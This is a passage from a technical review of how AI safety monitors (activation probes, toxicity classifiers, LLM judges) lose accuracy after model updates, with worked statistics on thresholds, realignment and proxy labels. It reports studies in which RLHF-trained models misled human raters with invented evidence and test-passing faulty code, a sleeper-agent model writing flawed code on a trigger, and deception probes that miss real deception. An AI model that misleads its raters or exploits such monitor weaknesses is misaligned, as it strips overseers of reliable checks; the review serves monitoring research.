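| Mistral 7B, base to instruct | 17.4 | 39.6% → 79.1% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
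| Gemma 2 9B, base to instruct | 6.8 | 41.3% → 68.1% | 0.920 → 0.921 |
| OLMo 2 7B, base to first instruction training | 5.9 | 71.0% → 89.8% | 0.973 → 0.976 |
| Llama 3 8B to Llama 3.1 8B, both base | 3.2 | 42.0% → 57.0% | 0.916 → 0.916 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, base to instruct | 1.6 | 37.1% → 42.7% | 0.909 → 0.913 |
| OLMo 2 7B, first to second stage of instruction training | 1.05 | 82.9% → 83.7% | 0.986 → 0.986 |
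| Mistral 7B Instruct, version 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.055 | 73.8% → 36.5% | 0.978 → 0.973 |

In the worst case, the false-positive rate rose about 15-fold, from 1.01% to 15.12%. The table gives 17.4 because it averages the ratios from the 1,000 splits. AUROC fell by only 0.0058, the largest change in any of the 18 cases. Scores for harmful prompts also rose, which doubled the share the probe caught. An operator who tested the probe only on harmful prompts would therefore have concluded that it had improved.

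The last row shows the opposite failure. The probe caught 73.8% of harmful prompts before the update and 36.5% after it, while false alarms almost disappeared. Users would have had less to complain about, even though the probe now missed almost two-thirds of harmful prompts. Only one of the 18 cases failed this way, which is too few to show how common such failures are.

Altogether, the false-positive rate at least doubled in ten cases and fell by more than half in one. These large changes occurred in nine of the ten cases that started from a base model and in two of the eight that started from an instruction-following one. Shire and Kim warn against attributing this difference to the kind of update, because the two phases also used different data and prompt formats. In three second-phase cases, the new version used a different template around the user's prompt, so the old and new versions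 did not receive exactly the same inputs.

### The two-moment model

Shire and Kim found that two numbers explain most of the change in the false-positive rate: the mean of the harmless prompts' scores and their standard deviation. Let μ₀ and σ₀ be these values before the update and μ₁ and σ₁ the values after it. The two-moment model replaces each old score s with

s̃ = μ₁ + (s − μ₀) σ₁/σ₀

and counts how many of the results reach the old threshold.

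Suppose the harmless scores follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so a threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of them. The update raises the mean to 0.5 and the standard deviation to 1.2. A harmless prompt that used to score 1.6 now scores 2.42 (0.5 + 1.6 × 1.2) and sets off a false alarm. The same happens to every harmless prompt that used to score above about 1.53 ((2.33 − 0.5)/1.2), which brings the false-positive rate to 6.4%. The higher mean alone would have raised it to 3.4%, and the wider spread alone to 2.6%.

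If the same formula applies to harmful prompts, raising the threshold to 0.5 + 2.33 × 1.2, or 3.30, restores the old operating point.

Before scoring the second phase, Shire and Kim recorded a prediction that the model would estimate the change in the false-positive rate to within a factor of 1.5 in at least 80% of 63 combinations of update and layer. It did so in 90.5%, but in most of the combinations the rate had barely changed. In the 22 where the rate had changed by more than a factor of 1.5, the model's estimate was accurate to within that factor in 17, compared with only 9 for a version that used the new mean but kept the old spread.

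The model can explain a change in the false-positive rate but not forecast it, because it needs the updated scores of the same prompts on which that rate is measured. It also leaves out harmful prompts, so it can't estimate how many of them the probe still catches.

In a further experiment, Shire and Kim trained one Mistral model with LoRA on different datasets and measured how far the average activation on harmless prompts moved. After 25 steps on PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, the shift had a length of 51, with each coordinate measured in its own standard deviations. The shift was almost perpendicular to the direction that the probe measures (cosine 0.041), but it still moved the average by about 2.1 along that direction (51 × 0.041). Training on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, produced a shift of 29 with a cosine of −0.001, or about −0.04 along the probe's direction.

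At the worst layer, the false-positive rate reached 21 times its target after the safety training and 1.6 times after the general training. The damage was greatest after 25 of the 400 training steps. Each dataset had only one training run, so the sizes of these effects might differ in another run.

### Re-setting the threshold

The easiest way to find this kind of failure is to keep the harmless prompts that set the original threshold, run them through the updated model, and count how many the probe flags. Across 156 combinations of update and layer in the first phase, this count detected 93.6% of the cases in which the false-positive rate had at least doubled or halved, and correctly indicated no such change in 88.6% of the others. A similar check that estimates the rate from the mean and standard deviation did about as well.

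A KS test on the same scores detected 96.6% of the failures but cleared only 54.3% of the other cases, since it also reacts to changes far from the threshold. A rule based on Duan's AUROC criteria detected 1.9% of the failures.

The threshold can be reset using the same prompts, to the score that 1% of them reach. In the nine first-phase cases, this brought the average false-positive rate back to between 0.98 and 1.02 times the target. A single recalibration is less exact because about ten of 1,000 prompts determine the threshold. The resulting rate has a standard deviation of about 0.3 percentage points around the 1% target.

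A new threshold doesn't always restore detection. In the case with the largest rise in false positives, the probe caught 39.6% of harmful prompts before the update and 35.1% after it, with a new threshold. On the second dataset, detection fell from 71.3% to 62.6% after the same update. In both cases, the probe became worse at ranking harmful prompts above harmless ones near the top of the score range, which no threshold can fix. In the other seven cases, detection stayed close to its old level or rose.

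Operators who haven't stored harmless prompts might use live traffic to repair the probe, but the result then depends on how much of that traffic is harmful. One method puts the new threshold at the same percentile of all traffic as the old one. This corrected for the change in the network when 1% of prompts were harmful both before and after the update. When the harmful share rose from 1% to 5%, a form of label shift, the extra harmful prompts took up the highest scores and pushed the threshold up. The false-positive rate fell to between 0.12 and 0.31 times the target, and on the main dataset the probe caught only 20% to 23% of harmful prompts.

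Another method recalculates the mean and standard deviation the probe uses to standardize each activation coordinate. This worked on a set of prompts that was half harmful, like the probe's training set. On traffic with 1% harmful prompts, it raised the false-positive rate to between 5 and 24 times the target. The original means lay midway between harmful and harmless activations, so recentering on mostly harmless traffic makes harmless prompts score as more harmful than they are.

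### Two definitions of failure

By Duan's criteria, none of the 18 main cases would count as a failure, although the threshold had failed in 11 of them. The two studies' criteria respond to different changes:

| Change in the scores | AUROC falls by at least 0.05 (Duan) | False-positive rate doubles or halves (Shire and Kim) |
|---|---|---|
| All scores rise by the same large amount | No | Yes |
| Harmful prompts' scores fall a lot, harmless ones stay | Yes | No |
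| Harmful prompts' scores fall a little, harmless ones stay | No | No |

The case in the last row can still be serious. Suppose harmless scores have a mean of 0, harmful scores have a mean of 3, and both are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. If the harmful mean falls to 2.6, AUROC drops only from 0.983 to 0.967 and the false-positive rate stays at 1%, but the share of harmful prompts caught falls from 75% to 61%. Duan's high-stakes probes resemble this example, with a small loss of AUROC and a 12-point loss of detection. A new threshold can't repair their loss, because detection at a 1% false-positive rate already assumes a threshold that suits the updated scores. An operator needs to check both error rates at the threshold in use.

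The studies also differ in how much AUROC fell after LoRA training, with a median drop of 0.037 in Duan's cells and a drop of about 0.009 in Shire and Kim's nine runs. Shire and Kim say their data can't explain the gap, but their probes probably had an easier task. They trained each probe on 3,200 prompts, while Duan had at most 595, and they chose the layer and regularization strength that worked best on held-out prompts. They also averaged activations over many tokens, while Duan used only the last token's.

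Some of their results support this explanation. AUROC fell by as much as 0.106 across all layers in the first phase, and by as much as 0.157 with weaker regularization. An operator whose probe uses a less favorable layer can't assume that the probe's ranking will hold up as well as in the main cases.

### Repairs as a diagnosis

A new threshold can't correct every change that a model update causes. Each repair that takes more effort can correct changes that the easier ones can't, so trying repairs in order of effort, starting with a new threshold, helps to identify what the update did.

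| Repair | What it needs | What it can correct |
|---|---|---|
| New threshold | Stored harmless prompts | Scores that have shifted or spread but kept their order |
| Realignment | The same unlabeled prompts run through both models | Information that has moved to other directions |
| New probe | Labeled prompts run through the updated model | Any change that leaves usable information in the activations |

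Realignment fits a matrix A so that, for many prompts, Aa′ is close to a, where a and a′ are the old and new activations for the same prompt. The frozen probe then uses Aa′. This can correct for the kind of update described earlier, which moves the signal for harmful prompts to a different coordinate from the one the probe uses. Pairs of old and new activations show which coordinate now carries the signal, and a matrix that moves its values back restores the probe's scores.

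If the updated model instead gave harmful and harmless prompts the same activations at a layer, neither a matrix nor a new probe could separate them at that layer.

Duan tried realignment on 216 cells, of which 111 had degraded enough to need repair, and it succeeded in all 111. Success required recovering only half of the lost AUROC, but most of the reported recoveries were far better. Privacy probes had lost 0.13 to 0.15 of AUROC and returned to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 originally. The probes got much worse when Duan fitted the realignment matrix to mismatched pairs of prompts, so the repair depended on a genuine correspondence between the two models' activations.

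Other results are less encouraging. Shire and Kim cite *Fighting the Drift* (2026), an anonymous study of OLMo 3 7B and Qwen3 4B, in which label-free alignment closed much of the gap but sometimes did worse than the frozen probe alone. In Shire and Kim's own experiments, realignment preserved AUROC but often left the false-positive rate off target. The rate was off by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 cases when they realigned with a matrix fitted by ridge regression, and in 13 of 27 when they used a map restricted to rotations and reflections. Anyone who realigns a probe should therefore set a new threshold.

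Training a new probe requires labels, but developers can reuse the old ones if the rubric is unchanged. They need new labels if they no longer have the old prompts, or if the monitor evaluates the new model's own behavior.

A successful repair identifies the cause only if simpler repairs have failed. A new probe also corrects a simple shift in scores, so its success alone doesn't show that any direction moved. Duan's sequence of repairs has this problem because it includes score calibration, but Duan judges each repair by AUROC, which the usual calibration methods can't change because they preserve the order of the scores. The 111 repairs are good evidence that information had moved and survived, but they don't show how often a new threshold would have been enough for an operator.

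If a new probe also fails, the signal may be missing from that layer, there may be too few labels, or a linear probe may be too simple to use the signal that remains. Other layers and a nonlinear probe are worth trying before concluding that the update erased the signal. If the monitor only classifies prompts, operators could also keep using the old probe on the old model's activations, though this requires running both models. That would not help if the monitor tracks what the new model does.

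### Anchored representations

Realignment repairs a probe after an update. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, instead try to make the probe less dependent on one model's coordinates from the start. They choose a few hundred examples as anchors and describe each activation by its angle to each anchor's activation:

angle(u, v) = arccos(u · v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖))

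An activation of (1, 0) makes an angle of 45° with an anchor at (1, 1) and 90° with one at (0, 1), so its anchored representation is (45°, 90°). With 300 anchors, each activation becomes 300 angles, however many coordinates it has. Bakker and Louizos first join the activations from several layers into one vector in the "global" version, and use one layer at a time in the "local" version.

They repeated part of Duan's experiment with two Qwen2.5 models, which they trained with LoRA or QLoRA to refuse harmful requests. The probes had to separate unsafe prompts from safe ones that sound unsafe. The table shows the range, in hundredths, of average changes in AUROC over four training settings.

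| Model | Ordinary probe | Global anchored probe | Local anchored probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | −8.0 to −9.8 | −3.3 to −4.2 | −4.0 to −7.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −4.8 to −8.1 | −0.1 to −1.2 | −6.5 to −13.0 |

The global probes held up much better than ordinary ones, but the anchors may not be the reason. Local anchored probes did worse than ordinary probes in all four settings on the larger model. The global probes also used six layers at once, while each ordinary probe used one, and the comparison includes no ordinary probe that uses the same six layers. Combining layers might account for much of the gain.

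In the main results, the anchors kept their activations from the old model. If an update mostly rotated all activations together, the angles to these old anchors would change, but the angles to anchors recomputed with the updated model would not. Recomputed anchors should then have worked clearly better. They often did for local probes, but for global probes the results were similar or worse, so a common rotation can't fully explain the update's effect. Bakker and Louizos measured changes in probe performance by AUROC, which doesn't show whether an old threshold would still give the intended false-positive rate.

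The anchors also allow probes to transfer between separately trained models. The controlled design doesn't cover such transfer because each model has its own answers and labels. In a test on math problems, probes used a model's partial solution to predict whether its final answer would be correct. On average, a probe selected on other models reached an AUROC of 0.780 on a model it hadn't seen, compared with 0.818 for an anchored probe trained on that model.

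On OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, however, the transferred probes reached only 0.524, while a probe trained on that model's own labels reached 0.787. The model's activations contained the relevant information, but the transferred probes' rule for reading it did not apply to this model. Detecting this failure required new labels.

### Does random noise resemble an update?

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, report a far more alarming result, but from artificial noise rather than a real model update. They trained classifiers of toxic comments on embeddings (lists of numbers that summarize a text) from two Qwen models, then added noise to the embeddings of test comments. With noise of σ = 0.028, AUROC fell from 0.85–0.90 to about 0.50, which is chance. The classifiers' average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, and they made 72% of their errors with confidence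 above 0.8.

Sahoo and colleagues' formula implies that noise of σ = 0.02 turns an embedding by about 31°, but they describe the turn as about 1°, which would make the classifiers remarkably fragile. The formula adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to each of at least 896 coordinates, then rescales the embedding to length 1. The total noise has a length of about 0.02 × √896, or 0.60, compared with 1 for the original embedding. Random noise in so many dimensions is almost perpendicular to the embedding, so the turn is about arctan 0.60, or 31°. At σ = 0.028 it is about 40°.

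The noise also differs from an update because it is drawn independently for each text. Two texts with nearly identical embeddings can therefore end up far apart, and no realignment can bring them back together. An update applies the same changed network to every prompt. Duan's new probes recovered almost all of the lost AUROC, and Shire and Kim could explain most changes in the false-positive rate by a common shift and stretch of the scores. Independent noise simulates an erased signal, which is the least common outcome in the experiments with real updates.

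Sahoo and colleagues also tried applying the same rotation or the same fixed displacement to every embedding, and reported a similar collapse. A rotation can make a frozen classifier fail while preserving all the information, and realignment could in principle undo it. The result for the displacement is puzzling, because adding the same vector to every embedding adds the same amount to every score from a linear classifier. The rescaling afterwards should change the order of the scores only slightly, so AUROC should have stayed almost unchanged.

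In an appendix, Sahoo and colleagues caution that real updates may behave differently from the noise they used to simulate them, and they recommend retraining safety classifiers after every model update. Duan's experiments are better evidence for that advice than the simulated noise, because they include real updates after which retraining worked. A more realistic simulation would measure how the representations of the same texts change between two actual versions of a model, then apply changes of that size and pattern.

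## When the labels come from an unreliable substitute for the truth

Most of the experiments so far used labels that there was little reason to doubt. Researchers know that a text is AI-written when they prompted a model to write it, and they can check solutions against an answer key. Companies that run monitors often have no such source, so they compare a monitor's output with the verdicts of a judge, a rater who has three minutes per answer, or a keyword rule. These verdicts are *proxy labels*, which are fallible substitutes for the truth, while *gold labels* come from the most trustworthy source available. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) surveys 373 studies and describes the same problem throughout AI evaluation and safety, where scores can improve while the quality they are meant to measure remains uncertain.

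### What a proxy label measures

Let Y be the true label, with Y = 1 for an output that violates a company's rules, and let Ŷ be the proxy label. For an input x, the proxy's sensitivity s(x) is its true-positive rate, and its specificity c(x) is one minus its false-positive rate. Then

P(Ŷ=1|x) = s(x) P(Y=1|x) + [1 − c(x)] [1 − P(Y=1|x)]

An analyst who has only proxy labels can estimate the left side of the equation but can't recover the true relation from it. The right side combines the true relation with the proxy's two error rates, and many combinations of the three give the same total.

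In an invented example, 20% of a model's outputs violate the rules, and a judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95. The judge flags 0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.05, or 22%, of the outputs as violations. A new model then replaces the old one.

| Situation | True violation rate | Sensitivity | Specificity | Rate the judge reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 20% | 0.90 | 0.95 | 22% |
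| New model, judge misses more | 20% | 0.60 | 0.95 | 16% |
| New model, fewer violations | 12.9% | 0.90 | 0.95 | 16% |
| New model, judge misses more and violations increase | 30.9% | 0.60 | 0.95 | 22% |

The second and third rows look identical to the company, but only the third is an improvement. In the last row, violations have increased by more than half, but the reported rate hasn't changed.

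The judge's overall sensitivity can also fall without any change in how it labels a given output. Suppose it detects 95% of violations in short answers and 45% in long ones, and the new model writes more long answers. Suppose also that the true violation rate is 20% and the judge's specificity is 95% for both lengths.

| | Share of old outputs | Share of new outputs | Sensitivity | Rate the judge reports |
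|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answers | 90% | 30% | 0.95 | 23% |
| Long answers | 10% | 70% | 0.45 | 13% |
| All old outputs | 100% | | 0.90 | 22% |
| All new outputs | | 100% | 0.60 | 16% |

A lower reported rate therefore has at least three possible causes: the truth changed, the proxy changed, or the same proxy now gets more of the outputs it handles badly. The last is a covariate shift, but it looks like concept drift to anyone whose features leave out length, as in the refusal-phrase example. If the truth changed, the monitor needs new labels and perhaps has to be replaced. If the judge changed, restoring its old prompt may be enough. If the judge does badly on long answers, its accuracy on those answers has to be improved.

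### An unchanged monitor can seem to get worse

Label errors also distort the monitor's measured performance. Suppose a monitor catches 80% of true violations and flags 10% of acceptable outputs on both models, and its mistakes are unrelated to the judge's. The company grades the monitor against the judge's labels, and the judge's sensitivity falls from 0.90 to 0.60.

| | True rate, both models | Against the judge, old model | Against the judge, new model |
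|---|---|---|---|
| True-positive rate | 80% | 67.3% | 62.5% |
| False-positive rate | 10% | 11.8% | 16.7% |

The monitor seems to have got worse on both measures. Most of the apparent rise in false alarms comes from real violations that the monitor caught and the judge missed. Retraining the monitor on the judge's new labels would teach it to miss them too.

If the monitor and the judge make the same mistakes, scoring the monitor against the judge overstates its accuracy. For example, a monitor trained on a judge's labels might learn to reproduce the judge's verdicts exactly. If the judge catches only 60% of the new model's violations, the monitor will also catch only 60%, but its score against the judge will be perfect.

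### Correcting for the proxy's error rates

If r is the reported rate and π the true one, then r = sπ + (1 − c)(1 − π). Solving for π gives

π = (r + c − 1) / (s + c − 1)

This is the same calculation that estimated the new class shares under label shift, with a judge replacing the monitor. For the old model it gives (0.22 − 0.05)/0.85, or 20%. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) similarly builds a judge's true-positive and false-positive rates into its estimates, and includes a stratified version for judges that do better on some kinds of output than on others.

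The correction works only with error rates that hold for the new model. If sensitivity has fallen to 0.60 but the analyst still uses 0.90, the correction changes a reported 16% to 12.9%, which is further from the true 20% than the uncorrected figure. When violations rose to 30.9%, correcting the reported 22% with the old error rates gives 20%, so the analyst would miss the increase.

Measuring the new error rates requires gold labels for some of the new model's outputs. Suppose experts label 200 outputs chosen at random, of which about 40 are violations. With a true rate of 20% and a sensitivity of 0.60, the corrected estimate has a standard error of about 3.8 percentage points, even if the reported rate is known exactly. Estimating the rate by counting the violations in the same 200 outputs gives a standard error of 2.8 points, so the formula is a poor use of a random sample. It helps more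 when the experts label a sample chosen to contain extra violations, because a direct count would then overstate how common they are.

### Human raters after preference training

There is direct evidence that raters' error rates depend on the model they rate. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compared models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In one task, 35 raters read a model's argument for one of two answers to a question about a long passage, and had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the other, 10 students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could write and run their own tests. The gold labels came from readers without a time limit in the first task and from about 34 tests per program in the second.

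| Task and training reward | Wrong outputs that raters accepted | Rater error rate, all outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model trained for the task | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, general reward model | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming, reward for passing two simple tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

In the first row, the raters' sensitivity to wrong answers fell from 59% to 35%. Wen and colleagues calculated the middle column only on questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so harder questions can't explain the rise in that column. The raters also spent at least as much time on the later outputs. Their approval rate rose by 6 to 14 percentage points after training, while the share of correct outputs barely rose.

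The trained models argued more consistently for wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence. Some of their faulty programs passed every test a rater wrote. The raters followed the same instructions throughout, so this looks like the third cause above, in which the proxy stays the same but is unreliable for the outputs being labeled.

A later review in ICLR Blogposts, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, found serious problems in the training. In the reading task, the software cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models never received the passage, so they could reward a plausible argument without being able to check it. Wen and colleagues replied that limited information was a deliberate part of the design.

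The reviewers re-ran one setting, the reading task with the general reward model, using a newer base model and full passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original study it had stayed near 50%. When they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, the model learned little, though its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. So the short passages weren't the only reason for the original result. The reviewers did not repeat the study with human raters.

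The ICLR Blogposts review greatly weakens the claim that ordinary preference training makes models misleading. It matters less for the claim about proxy error, because raters in the reading task accepted many more wrong answers from one version of the model than from the other, even with the passage in front of them and however that version was produced. It is still unknown how often an ordinary new release has an effect this large.

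### Judges that make the same mistakes as the model

A judge that believes the same false things as the model it grades will accept the model's wrong answers. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested whether judges favor models that resemble them. They measured resemblance by how far two models agree beyond what their accuracy would produce by chance:

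κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

If two models each get 80% of yes/no questions right, by chance they would both be right on 64% of questions and both wrong on 4%, so their expected agreement is 68%. If they actually agree on 84%, κ is 0.16/0.32, or 0.5. The researchers' own measure extends this to multiple-choice questions and accounts for each model's confidence.

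Goel and colleagues had nine judge models grade 39 models on 8,707 questions without an answer key. Every judge tended to give higher scores to models that were more similar to it. Better models might also be more similar to good judges, so the researchers controlled for accuracy. The correlation between similarity and score remained positive for all nine judges, between 0.35 and 0.65. For example, Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of answers by the smaller Qwen2.5-7B correct but only 67% of those by Llama 3.1 70B, although the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%).

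This evidence is correlational, and accuracy on multiple-choice questions is an imperfect control for the accuracy of the free-text answers that the judges graded. Still, it suggests that a judge's error rates depend on both the judge and the model it grades, so rates measured on one model can't be assumed to hold for a new one. Goel and colleagues also found that the mistakes of more capable models overlap more. If that trend continues, a strong judge may miss a larger share of mistakes as the models it grades get stronger.

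Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) show in *Reliability without Validity* how much a judge's accuracy depends on what it grades, though they did not test resemblance. They ran 21 judges on three benchmarks. On MT-Bench, where experts labeled the comparisons, Llama 3.3 70B agreed with the experts on 84% of the comparisons that weren't ties, and Claude Opus 4.6 on 85%. On JudgeBench, where the labels record objective correctness, the figures were 66% and 96%. An operator who had tested the two judges only on MT-Bench would have had little reason to prefer either.

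Repeating the same judgments does not reveal this kind of error. Two of the judges gave nearly the same verdicts each time they graded a pair but strongly favored answers in one position. One of them, Qwen 3 8B, picked the answer in its favored position in about 69% of comparisons, while an unbiased judge would be near 50%.

### "Told to deceive" and "deceived"

Examples labeled by raters or judges at least have a correct label, even when the rater or judge gets it wrong. Researchers training probes to detect deception often have no gold labels, so they usually instruct a model to deceive in some conversations and be honest in others, and use the instruction as the label.

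In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) checked how well labels based on the model's instructions matched its behavior. The main dataset contains 1,000 answers that Gemma 3 models gave when instructed to answer falsely and 1,000 that they gave when instructed to be honest. In 29% to 41% of the examples labeled "deceptive", the model gave the correct answer anyway, so it may not have deceived anyone.

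The probes scored these examples just like the others. For the 27-billion-parameter model, AUROC was 1.000 when the model had answered falsely and 0.998 when it had answered correctly. Such a high score is suspicious. If 350 of the 1,000 "deceptive" examples contain no deception, a probe that recognizes only the instruction would still have an AUROC of 1 against these labels. A probe that recognized actual deception perfectly, and gave all other examples the same score, would have an AUROC of (650 + 350/2)/1,000, or about 0.83. A probe can therefore score higher on this benchmark by detecting the instruction than by detecting deception.

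Kumar points out that the probes might instead detect an intention to deceive. A correct answer doesn't rule out that intention, since a model that is wrong about a fact can state the truth while trying to lie. The labels therefore can't be used to tell which of the two the probes detect.

The same ambiguity affects Kumar's results on new inputs. When models answered in unfamiliar styles, such as slang or pirate speech, the performance of the largest model's probe fell to chance. Training probes on four styles raised the average AUROC on four others to between 0.979 and 0.983. This is good evidence that gaps in the training data caused the original failure, but it doesn't show that the improved probes detect deception, because the labels still record which instruction the model received.

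Another of Kumar's tests took probes trained on the factual questions and applied them to a dataset whose labels record whether a model's answer contradicts its own estimated belief. For the largest model, AUROC was 0.147, so the probe scored the honest answer as more deceptive in about 85% of pairs of one honest and one deceptive answer. The relation between activations and labels had reversed, but "deceptive" also meant something different in the two datasets. Either a changed definition or a changed representation of deception would produce this result.

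Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, explain why better labels are hard to get. They want to detect strategic deception, in which a system systematically tries to create a false belief in order to achieve something. They identify three obstacles:

- **Reflexes.** A model trained to give wrong answers to users named Alice may be following a learned trigger, without trying to make Alice believe anything.
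- **Roleplay.** A model told to play a liar may only be following instructions in what it treats as fiction.
- **Changed beliefs.** A prompt can alter what a model treats as true, so a statement that contradicts its answer elsewhere may still be honest.

Researchers can distinguish a reflex from a strategy by varying the situation and checking whether the model's behavior depends on what the other party believes. Each kind of behavior needs its own investigation. Smith and colleagues also discuss easier options, such as detecting any statement the model believes to be false or taking labels from its written reasoning. They consider these useful but expect most to face similar problems.

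Without gold labels, nobody can measure the sensitivity and specificity that the correction formula needs. The gap between instruction and behavior can also change with the model. Suppose 70% of an old model's "deceptive" examples contain deception, but only 40% of a new model's do because it follows such instructions less often. A probe that detects only the instruction keeps its AUROC of 1 on both, but the share of its alarms that concern actual deception drops from 70% to 40%. Kumar planned a dataset of models deliberately failing capability tests but left it out because the models rarely complied.

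Labels for deliberately induced behavior may also be a poor guide to behavior that nobody intended. One probing method had separated flawed from correct programs almost perfectly (AUROC 0.993) in a "sleeper agent", a model trained to write flawed code after a trigger. When Wen and colleagues tried the method on their own RLHF-trained model, it did little better than guessing.

### Gold-labeled anchors

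Where gold labels do exist, an operator can use them to check whether the judge has changed. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, proposes having the current judge repeatedly score an *anchor set*, a fixed set of outputs that people have already labeled. Since the outputs and human labels stay the same, a lasting change in the gap between the judge's scores and those labels must come from the judge.

Li's main set-up uses 200 anchors. A cheap judge scores every new output, and a stronger judge scores 30% of them. After every five outputs, the stronger judge also scores one randomly chosen anchor. Two betting tests of the kind described earlier run side by side, one for a drop in the quality of new outputs and the other for a change in the gap on the anchors. If the anchor test raises an alarm first, or within a set delay after the quality test (the guard window), the system attributes the problem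 to the judge. If only the quality test raises an alarm, the system attributes the problem to the product.

Li simulated streams of 1,200 outputs from two datasets, one of chatbot answers and one of summaries. In each stream, the judge changed after 300 outputs.

| Change | Correct verdicts, chatbot answers | Correct verdicts, summaries |
|---|---|---|
| New judge version (Gemini 3.1 Pro to 3.5 Flash) | 60 of 60 | 50 of 60 |
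| Stricter instructions for the same judge, guard window of 300 | 110 of 120 | 120 of 120 |
| No change | 58 of 60 | 58 of 60 |

In half of the runs with stricter instructions, the product also got worse, but Li still counts "judge" as the correct verdict. The rule isn't designed to identify both changes, because a changed judge can't provide reliable evidence about the product.

Detection depends heavily on the number of anchors. With 50 anchors and one anchor score per 20 outputs, the system detected the new judge version, which raised scores by at most 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1, in only 4 of 60 runs on each dataset. When Li shortened the guard window from 300 outputs to 50, the system wrongly blamed the product in 29 of the 120 chatbot-answer runs with stricter instructions, up from 10. An ordinary significance test, repeated after every anchor score, raised false alarms in 75% of chatbot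 streams in which nothing had changed.

Anchors cannot reveal that an unchanged judge makes more mistakes on a new model. In the running example, the judge's sensitivity falls from 0.90 to 0.60 because the new model writes longer answers. The anchors are old outputs, so the judge scores them as before. The reported violation rate falls from 22% to 16%, which looks like better quality. Li's quality test reacts only to drops in quality, so the system would raise no alarm.

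To detect this, operators need gold labels for some of the new model's outputs as well. Together, the two sets can separate the three causes:

| Cause | Judge's scores on old anchors | Judge's error rates on new outputs |
|---|---|---|
| The judge changed | Change | Usually change |
| The same judge handles the new outputs badly | Stay the same | Change |
| The true violation rate changed | Stay the same | Stay the same |

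The last row assumes that the new violations are as easy to spot as the old ones. Li also warns that the human labels on the anchors can go out of date. If the company's standards change, a judge that correctly follows the new ones will seem to have drifted until someone relabels the anchors.

### Prediction-powered inference

Operators who have gold labels for some new outputs and judge labels for all of them can combine the two. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, starts with the judge's average on all the outputs and adds the average difference between gold and judge labels in the gold-labeled sample:

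estimate = average of Ŷ on all outputs + average of (Y − Ŷ) on the gold-labeled sample

In the running example, the judge flags 16% of the new model's outputs. It misses 40% of the violations, or 8% of all outputs, and wrongly flags 4% of all outputs. In a large random sample, the violation rate is therefore 4 percentage points higher by the gold labels than by the judge's labels, and adding this difference to 16% gives the correct rate of 20%. The analyst does not need to estimate sensitivity or specificity separately. With 200 gold labels, the standard error is about 2.4 points, compared with 2.8 for a simple count of violations in the gold labels and 3.8 for the correction formula.

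The estimate is unbiased however bad the judge is, as long as the gold-labeled outputs are a random sample of the outputs being evaluated. *Estimate Level Adjustment For Inference With Proxies Under Random Distribution Shifts* (Wilkins-Reeves, Darmon and Sinha, 2026) points out that the method assumes the proxy and the truth are related in the same way in the labeled and unlabeled data. Gold labels from the old model break that assumption here. The average difference on the old model was 20% − 22%, or −2 points, so the estimate for the new model would be 14%.

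If the mix of outputs is all that has changed, importance weights can make the old gold labels usable again. In the example with short and long answers, the average difference is −3 points for short answers and +7 for long ones, on both models. Old short answers get a weight of 30/90, or 1/3, and old long answers get a weight of 70/10, or 7. The weighted average difference is 0.3 × (−3) + 0.7 × 7, or +4 points, which again gives an estimate of 20%. The weights don't help if the judge has changed, or if the new model's long answers are more convincing than the old model's.

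### How many gold labels a judge can save

A tuned version of the method multiplies the judge's labels by the weight that makes the estimate most precise. If the judge has labeled a very large number of outputs, n gold labels are then as informative as n/(1 − ρ²) gold labels without a judge, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's labels and the truth. In the running example, ρ² falls from 0.67 on the old model to 0.36 on the new one, so each gold label goes from being as informative as about three without a judge to about 1.6.

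*Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that a judge no more accurate than the model it evaluates can't reduce the number of gold labels needed by more than half.

The binary case shows where the limit comes from. Suppose a model answers 80% of questions correctly and a judge's verdicts on those answers are also right 80% of the time. A judge could reach that accuracy by approving every answer, which would provide no information. The most informative judge with the same accuracy rejects all the wrong answers, which are 20% of the total, and also mistakenly rejects correct answers that make up another 20%. For that judge, ρ² is 0.375, so each gold label is equivalent to 1/(1 − 0.375), or 1.6, gold labels used without the judge. In general, if the model and judge have the same accuracy p, and p is at least one half, the maximum is 2p, which approaches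 2 as p approaches 1.

The condition is likely to hold when a company uses an old judge to evaluate a stronger new model, which is when it would most like to use fewer gold labels. The limit may not apply if checking an answer is easier than producing it, as when the judge can run a program's tests. The limit is also only on how far a judge can reduce the number of gold labels needed for an accurate average. A judge can still be useful for finding individual violations for experts to review.

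### Using the size of past errors

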